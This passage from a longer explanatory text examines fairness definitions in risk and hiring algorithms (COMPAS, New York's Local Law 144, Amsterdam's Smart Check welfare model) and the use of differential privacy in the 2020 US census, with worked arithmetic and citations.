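| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

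Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a rating meant about the same for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own table supports this, as 63 per cent of the black defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white defendants.

ProPublica answered that this was how the program looked to its customers, who are mainly judges. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be rated higher risk anyway. Both questions involve the 805 black defendants who were rated higher risk but did not reoffend. They make up 37 per cent of the black defendants rated higher risk and 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend.

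### The definitions as formulas

Chouldechova (2017) writes these positions as formulas in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. S is the score, Y is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise, and b and w are the two groups. The sign ∣ means "given". The last column applies the five-point tolerance from the lending example.

| Definition | Formula | Black | White | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
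| Demographic parity | P(S > 4 ∣ b) = P(S > 4 ∣ w) | 58.8% | 34.8% | no |
| Equal error rates: false positives | P(S > 4 ∣ Y = 0, b) = P(S > 4 ∣ Y = 0, w) | 44.8% | 23.5% | no |
| Equal error rates: false negatives | P(S ≤ 4 ∣ Y = 1, b) = P(S ≤ 4 ∣ Y = 1, w) | 28.0% | 47.7% | no |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ S > 4, b) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S > 4, w) | 63.0% | 59.1% | yes |

Anyone with the records can work out these answers and get the same result. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify in criminal courts but considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions. ProPublica bases its complaint on equal error rates, and Northpointe bases its defence on predictive parity.

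### Why a program usually cannot satisfy both

Chouldechova showed that the two definitions are linked by simple arithmetic. Four quantities describe how a rating works in one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk.
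- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

For a group of N people:

1. N·p people reoffend, and the program rates N·p·(1 − FNR) of them as higher risk. These are the true positives, TP.
2. N·(1 − p) people do not reoffend, and the program rates N·(1 − p)·FPR of them as higher risk. These are the false positives, FP.
3. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
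4. Inserting the first two expressions and dividing by N·(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, and the program rates 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 others as higher risk, so FPR is 0.40. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4, and the program rates 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 160 of the 600 others as higher risk, so FPR is 0.27.

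The program could equalise the error rates by giving the higher-risk rating to 80 more non-reoffenders in the second group. But that group's PPV would fall to 0.5, and nobody in the first group would be better off. The program could instead raise the cutoff for the first group, which would lower that group's false positive rate but miss more of its reoffenders.

In ProPublica's data, the base rate is 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Because these rates differ, a program with equal PPVs must have unequal error rates. Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff was too low and suggested counting only scores of 8 or more as high risk. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persists at that cutoff, and ProPublica found that black defendants were then three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high-risk.

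The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the program never gives a higher-risk rating to anyone who does not reoffend, because PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, even if the program misses some reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about three requirements for scores that are meant as probabilities. The first, calibration, is that in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. A program can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

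A short calculation shows why. Let m₁ be the average score of reoffenders and m₀ that of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate:

p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁)

If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, where the right-hand side becomes 0/0. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

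Each definition of fairness is therefore as clear a predicate as the limit on a loan. The definitions are hard to satisfy together, and better software would not have settled the dispute unless it eliminated false positives. Engineers also look for compromises between conflicting requirements, such as keeping a long following distance and filling a motorway lane. A compromise between definitions of fairness determines which people will bear more of the errors. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

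### What the formulas take from the records

The value of Y comes from police and court records. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, but some offenders are never caught, and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 90 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 70 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 45 and 35 per cent. The arithmetic behind the conflict uses these recorded rates, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

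The records can also contain mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whose screening dates should have excluded them. Correcting this lowered the share of reoffenders from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The error rates hardly changed, because the false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders. PPV is calculated across both groups, so it depends on the share of reoffenders. If the error rates stayed the same, the identity implies that PPV for all defendants would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent, meaning that nearly half of the people rated higher risk would not have reoffended.

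Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Northpointe, the developer, argued that a rating meant about the same for black and white defendants, but the same rating meant different things for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

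The cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. To minimise the total harm, a court would treat people as higher risk if their probability of reoffending exceeded 28 per cent at a ratio of 2.6, or about 6 per cent at a ratio of 15. Defendants bear most of the harm from false alarms and might estimate the ratio differently.

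What happens after the rating matters as well. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which people rated high risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of the first group − FPR of the second)

If defendants rated high-risk spent ten months in custody and all others spent none, then at the COMPAS error rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two months longer in custody on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. But some programs use risk scores to decide who gets extra help. In those programs, the same gap in false positive rates would give black defendants who did not need help more of it than white defendants who did not need it.

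### Proving group fairness for a population

Once someone has chosen a definition, a tool can try to prove that a program meets it. For group fairness, the proof needs a population model, which describes how common each kind of person is. FairSquare, one of the tools Wing mentions, takes the decision program and the population model as input. It treats the required probabilities as weighted volumes. The set of people who get a certain decision forms a region, and FairSquare weights each part of the region by how common such people are.

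Suppose a program gives a higher-risk rating to anyone who is under 25 or has at least three previous arrests. In the population model, 30 per cent of both groups are under 25. Three or more arrests occur in 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, regardless of age. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The people under 25 form one box, with a probability of 0.30 in each group.
2. The people aged 25 or over with at least three arrests form a second box. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 in group A and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in group B.
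3. The boxes do not overlap, so the program gives the rating to 44 per cent of group A and 58 per cent of group B.
4. The gap of 14 points violates the five-point rule.

The region usually has a more complicated shape for a learned program. The tool fills the region with more and more boxes to get a lower bound on the probability, and fills the space outside it to get an upper bound. It can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to answer the question.

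Choosing which population to compare can be an ethical decision. Suppose the police arrest 1 per cent of adults in group A and 2 per cent in group B, and the program gives 44 per cent of defendants in each group a higher-risk rating. Demographic parity holds exactly for defendants. But among all adults, 0.44 per cent of group A and 0.88 per cent of group B get the rating. The tool can calculate both comparisons, but a court might say that it is responsible only for the people who come before it, while residents of a heavily policed district might consider the comparison among all adults more important.

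Equal error rates and predictive parity require a model that also specifies who will reoffend. If that model is based on arrest records, any bias in policing carries over to the model and to any proof based on it.

### Comparing two people

Individual fairness compares the decisions for two similar people and needs no population model. For neural networks, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, start from this requirement:

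for all x and x′ with different protected attributes and ‖x_n − x′_n‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here x_n stands for the unprotected attributes, and ε is how far these may differ. With ε = 0, this is the earlier rule that changing only an applicant's recorded sex must not change the result. A larger ε also covers people who are similar, but the requirement soon becomes too strict. If ε allows a difference of one arrest, a program that gives a higher-risk rating to anyone with three or more arrests would violate it, because a black and a white defendant get different ratings when one has two arrests and the other has three, whichever of them has more.

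Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only if the network is confident enough about at least one of the two people. Their tool extends an existing verifier, Marabou, and joins two copies of the network, using the technique described for security policies. It can also search for the lowest confidence at which the network is fair. They tested it on four networks.

The exception for low confidence removes the guarantee for people near the cutoff, whose outcomes a small bias is most likely to change. This may be acceptable if a person decides the uncertain cases, but if the program decides them too, the proof covers only its easier decisions.

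General-purpose verifiers can also check such requirements. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) add two small networks to the network being tested. The first generates every permitted pair of people, and the second checks whether the two decisions agree. Both are built by hand, so they express the requirement exactly.

Courts and banks mostly work with tables of facts about people, and many developers prefer collections of decision trees to neural networks for such data. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) present BoxQTE, a tool that checks whether a fairness violation exists and measures how much of the input space is fair. Decision trees divide this space into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same answer. BoxQTE uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that differ in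 the protected attribute and have opposite answers, then adds up the space in which violations occur.

The researchers trained models of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, on five public data sets. The table shows some results for ε = 0.

| Model predicts | Protected attribute | Share of inputs for which changing it never matters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| income above $50,000 | sex | 100% | under 0.1 s |
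| whether a client opens a term deposit | age | 91.8% | 102 s |
| reoffending (COMPAS data) | race | 97.2% | 34 s |
| reoffending (COMPAS data) | sex | 98.5% | 34 s |
| credit risk | sex | 97.8% | 31 s |

(The third of these rows is labelled "age" in one of the paper's tables, but its running time matches the result for race.) BoxQTE finished all 25 tasks in its main comparison, including some with a non-zero ε, within the ten-minute limit. It took 131 seconds on average. A more general method finished at most nine. The running time rises steeply with model size, because 50 trees with eight endings each allow up to 8⁵⁰ combinations, although most are impossible.

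The percentages describe possible inputs, which may not resemble the people a court sees. A 19-year-old with 30 previous convictions counts as much as a 19-year-old with none. The 2.8 per cent of inputs for which race matters could therefore include hardly any real defendants or a large share of them. Finding out would again require a population model.

These results also concern models that the researchers themselves trained. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe kept the calculations behind COMPAS secret. Outsiders could compare its scores with later arrests but could not prove anything about how it would score every possible defendant.

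### When one fact about a person implies another

A fairness check that changes one attribute at a time can test impossible combinations of attributes. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a program that awards a bonus to anyone who is male and has met their goals, or is female and has met their goals. If everyone is recorded as either male or female, everyone who has met their goals gets the bonus. But a checker that changes "male" from yes to no and leaves "female" at no creates a person recorded as neither, finds that the bonus disappears, and wrongly reports discrimination.

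Ignoring such constraints can also hide discrimination, and even a check that respects them may miss it. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. Company policy requires mothers to take both kinds of leave and bars part-time fathers from taking both. The rule therefore excludes every part-time mother and no part-time father, but because it never mentions sex, comparing employees who differ only in sex cannot reveal the discrimination.

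Cooper and Bousdira therefore look at the reasons for a decision. For them, a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision for every person who could exist, unless another reason covers the same people and more. A part-time mother's refusal has just one such reason, that she is a woman and works part-time. Because it includes her sex, the decision is unfair. They compare three requirements on a whole program:

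- two possible people who differ only in protected attributes always get the same decision,
- every decision has at least one reason without a protected attribute,
- no decision has a reason with a protected attribute.

If the constraints never connect protected attributes with other attributes, all three are equivalent. The first can be checked with a single call to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The known methods for the other two need more powerful solvers. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how large a program these methods can handle.

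### Choosing who counts as similar

Most links between facts are only tendencies, unlike a constraint such as "only mothers take this kind of leave", which always holds. A person's race may affect where they live, which affects how often the police stop them and how many arrests they have. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, the causal-model comparison used in the lending example, to address such links.

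Cooper and Bousdira describe a simpler, purely logical version. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The decision may depend only on facts that no chain of arrows connects to a protected attribute. In the example above, a risk score could not use previous arrests at all unless the arrow from race to place of residence were removed.

Many people would find a ban on using previous arrests too strict. Researchers therefore allow "resolving variables", facts that a protected attribute influences in a way that practitioners accept as non-discriminatory. If a court treats previous arrests as a resolving variable, the score may use them. Cooper and Bousdira leave this choice to experts in the field.

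The similarity measure requires the same kind of choice. Besides previous arrests, the COMPAS formula uses education and employment. Suppose two defendants have the same record, but only one has a job. If employment counts as a relevant difference, the program may rate them differently and still pass. Someone who thinks that employers discriminate against black applicants may consider the two defendants alike and demand the same rating.

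## Fairness in administration: New York's hiring audits and Amsterdam's welfare model

A public body that adopts a fairness formula has to choose a definition and decide who must apply it, to which data, and what happens after a bad result. New York City requires some employers to publish a fairness statistic about their hiring software. Amsterdam used a different statistic to correct a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

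### A ratio without a pass mark

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

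impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the software advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 22 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.73 for women. The impact ratio expresses demographic parity as a proportion, so it is stricter than a five-point limit on the difference between rates when an employer selects few people. Rates of 3 and 2.2 per cent differ by less than one point but still give a ratio of 0.73.

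If the software only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could therefore publish a ratio of 1 even if nearly all the people it interviews are men.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 requires no particular ratio. Under this law, an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software. The city has therefore prescribed a calculation but no predicate that the result must satisfy. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a low ratio may help someone who sues under them.

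### Employers who judge their own case

The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

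For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice. Eleven had both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

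These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. A company without a published audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiry, 23 said the law did not cover them. One said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

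Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it, which could be rational, since a discrimination lawsuit may cost more than the fine.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and only one has to fall below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53 per cent.

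### What a published ratio can hide

Auditors may combine data from different jobs and even from different employers. The following invented figures show how this can hide a large difference:

| Job | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 30 of 300 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.5 |
| Sales | 50 of 100 (50%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 0.5 |
| Both combined | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.0 |

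Women advance half as often as men in each job, but the combined ratio shows no gap because most women applied for the job that was easier to get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends calculating the ratio separately for each position, and notes that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data.

Many applicants also do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If n members of a group applied, s of them advanced, and the sex or race of x further applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

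s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example with 150 women, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If the rate for men stays at 30 per cent, the rate for women could be anywhere from 16.5 to 41.5 per cent, and their impact ratio from 0.55 to 1.38. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28 per cent.

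The definition of the ratio is simple, but auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. No ratio should exceed 1, since the comparison is with the most successful group, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. The rules also let auditors use "test data" if there is too little real data, and some generated applicants' scores at random. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

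### Checking the audits

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department found one problem in published audits from 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

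Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts such bias audits itself, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller to the hotline was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is weak reassurance when outsiders cannot distinguish a violation from an exemption. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

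Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. But the law sets no minimum ratio for the department to enforce.

### Amsterdam's choice of definition

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate further. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, have more of them end in a rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It shared the model's code with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

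The model calculated a risk score from 15 data points, including income, assets and housing. It did not use nationality or sex, but its designers knew other data could act as proxies for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version. TP and FP are again the numbers of true and false positives, and TN is the number of people the model correctly did not flag.

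| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the false positive share because unnecessary investigations harm people and it wanted to spread this burden evenly across groups.

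This choice has a drawback for applicants with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that they made up about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the false positive share to 10 per cent in both groups, the model would still have flagged about 19 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 25 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. Those non-Dutch applicants might have preferred equal false positive rates.

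### The correction and the pilot

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, suppose that 40 of the 100 Western applicants in the training data were marked as worth investigating, as were 60 of the 100 non-Western applicants.

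1. Each of the 40 marked Western cases counts 1.25 times, which gives a total weight of 50. Each of the 60 unmarked ones counts 0.83 times, which also gives 50.
2. Each of the 60 marked non-Western cases counts 0.83 times, and each of the 40 unmarked ones 1.25 times. Both totals are again 50.
3. Half of each group, by weight, is now worth investigating, so a model trained on these data gains less from facts that merely indicate nationality.

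In Amsterdam, the correction nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as expected when fairness definitions conflict. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. (The city's description of the model in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says the pilot ran from April to July.) The bias was now reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those staff had selected.

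Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the failure to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. The correction had worked on earlier applications, which did not guarantee that it would work on new ones.

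The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, and gives the model's bias, its failure to outperform staff and growing political pressure as the background. A council of welfare recipients that the city had consulted had "sharply criticized the project". Even if the model had satisfied the chosen formula perfectly, it would still have been an open question whether the city should use a model at all to select welfare applicants for investigation.

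### Whether a formula can replace a legal judgment

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that automating non-discrimination in Europe may be impossible because EU law deliberately provides no fixed test. Under that law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In a case about Smart Check, a judge might have to decide which groups to compare, whether a flag counts as a disadvantage or only a home visit does, and whether finding incorrect applications justifies the gap between groups. The false positive share would be useful evidence but could not settle the case.

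This argument rules out a formula as the final test of legality, but not as evidence. Wachter and colleagues want to build fairness into automated systems as far as possible while leaving interpretation to judges. New York could similarly defend its lack of a pass mark by saying that employers must publish the numbers and courts decide whether the law was broken. That defence is weak if applicants cannot find the numbers or employers with bad numbers do not publish them, because few cases will then reach a court.

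The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors warn against mistaking a formula for the social concept it represents. New York provides several examples. Early news reports wrongly said the law required companies to prove their software was free of bias. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the published audit apparently did not report how many people were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

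### Fairness statistics as measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat a fairness statistic as a measurement that people must check for validity (whether it captures what they mean by fairness) and reliability (whether it gives consistent results) before relying on it. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that nobody should use an invalid measurement, however reliable it is, and that researchers often skip working out what unfairness means in a particular setting.

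The impact ratio can be unreliable or invalid. Two auditors who choose different comparison groups can get different ratios from the same data, which makes the measurement unreliable. Merging jobs gives a reliable result, since anyone can reproduce it, but the result may be invalid because it can conceal the kind of disadvantage the law is about.

In Amsterdam, the difficulty was in the data, as with the arrest records behind the COMPAS figures. Staff assigned the label "worth investigating", and the city admitted that this involved subjective judgment. If staff tended to see problems in non-Dutch people's applications where there were none, and the model flagged the same people, those flags would count as correct and the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants would look lower than it was.

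### What the formula brought to light

Defenders of explicit formulas can reply that human officials make the same choices without disclosing them. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose the bias of their human reviewers, so a candidate who avoids the software has no bias figures for human review. When Amsterdam measured its existing process, it found that staff wrongly investigated women more often than men. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both fairness metrics and the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice often leave their normative assumptions implicit.

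Smart Check is the better evidence for this reply. Because the city had written down its definition, outsiders could see which measure it had chosen and calculate the results under others. The city later used the same formula to find that its correction had failed. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to some extent, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but outsiders could still examine the system more closely than they could have examined a caseworker's private judgment.

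Having a model does not guarantee such openness. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Measurement also comes late for those affected, because one can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, as Hilde Weerts points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*.

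The reply therefore supports measuring decisions more than automating them. Amsterdam could have calculated the same statistics for its caseworkers, published them and tried to correct the imbalance between men and women without building a model.

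## Privacy: differential privacy in a census and a language model

Amsterdam could not share individual records with the journalists, so it gave them totals. But totals can reveal facts about individuals too. If a city publishes the total income of a street with and without one household, anyone can work out that household's income by subtraction.

Privacy has had a precise definition, differential privacy, since 2006, and the 2020 US census and a Google language model both rely on proofs based on it. This makes privacy the hardest case for the rule of thumb, under which privacy should be hard to express as a formula because people disagree about what others may know about them.

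### What differential privacy requires

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed the definition. It applies to a program M that takes a set of data, uses random numbers and releases a result. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in only one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

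One person's record must therefore make little difference to what the program is likely to release. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, that record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. δ allows rare exceptions and must be tiny. A program that published each person's complete record with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but it would expose about 1,000 people in a population of a million.

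Differential privacy limits how much an individual record can affect the results, whereas noninterference would forbid any effect and make statistics useless. The inequality must hold for every possible data set, so a proof needs no model of the population, unlike a proof of the five-point rule for loans. The probabilities in the inequality come only from random numbers that the program generates, and engineers know their distribution.

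### A survey about shoplifting

Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, shows how this works. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each answer is then true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Someone who has shoplifted says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is 3 times the smaller, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. If an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the person had shoplifted, a "yes" can raise that to at most 75 per cent.

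The researchers can still estimate how common shoplifting is. If a share p of people have shoplifted, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 20 per cent. This method makes the estimate less accurate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth.

If the researchers ask everyone again and people flip new coins, someone who has shoplifted says "yes" twice with probability 9/16, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, so ε = 2 ln 3. The ε values of separate releases add up, a property called composition. Statisticians therefore call ε a privacy-loss budget, and each release an agency makes uses up part of it.

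Processing a result after its release doesn't use any of the budget. If someone feeds the released answers into another program, each possible output corresponds to some set of original answers, and the inequality already covers every such set. This remains true if the person also has voter lists or a faster computer, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data.

Differential privacy does not prevent people from inferring things about someone from facts about a group. If the survey finds that 80 per cent of pupils at a school have shoplifted, shopkeepers may start following every pupil there, including those who did not take part. The definition only limits how much a pupil's own answer contributes to that outcome.

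### Why the census changed its method

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In 2000 and 2010, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby before it calculated its tables. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, explain why the Bureau, where both worked, gave this up. The 2010 census published about 150 billion statistics, many of them for blocks with an average of 29 people. From a small part of these tables, a team at the Bureau reconstructed individual records, and 91.8 per cent matched the confidential ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. (For most adults, the age only had to fall within the right range of a few years.)

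The reconstructed records contained no names, so an attacker would still have to link them to other data. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who work with census data at the University of Minnesota, argued that chance alone could explain many of the matches in an earlier version of the experiment.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau developed the TopDown Algorithm. It adds random noise to counts at several geographic levels and then adjusts them so that they add up across levels and none is negative. The Bureau published some figures exactly, including the state populations that determine each state's seats in Congress. The guarantee does not cover what these figures reveal.

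### Who chose ε for the census

A committee of Bureau officials, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, chose the budget. A Bureau presentation in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes it as "set as policy, not hard-wired". The value rose steeply between the first test and the final data, according to announcements by the Census Bureau (2019) and the Census Bureau (2021):

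| Data | ε | Largest permitted ratio, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 12.2 | about 200,000 |
| 2020 redistricting data | 19.61 | about 330 million |

The final budget was 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. The committee raised the budget after users of the demonstration data complained about errors in the figures for tribal areas and small towns and in the figures on race and ethnicity. It refused requests for nearly perfect accuracy at the block level.

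With ε = 0.25, an attacker who considers two versions of someone's record equally likely can become at most 56 per cent sure of one of them. With ε = 19.61, the limit is nearly 100 per cent. That is the worst case, for an attacker who uses all the published tables. *Census TopDown* (2022) describes how the Bureau divides the budget among geographic levels and questions. A single table therefore reveals much less. At ε = 19.61 the formula offers little assurance that an attack would fail, though it does not prove that one would succeed. Ruggles, quoted by News Center Maine, said that the inventors of differential privacy regarded such a high value as "pointless".

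Others thought the noise did too much damage. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* notes that some blocks appear to have children but no adults. These oddities usually disappear when users combine blocks. Alabama sued to stop the method, but the case was dropped, and states across the country drew their voting districts with the noisy data, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

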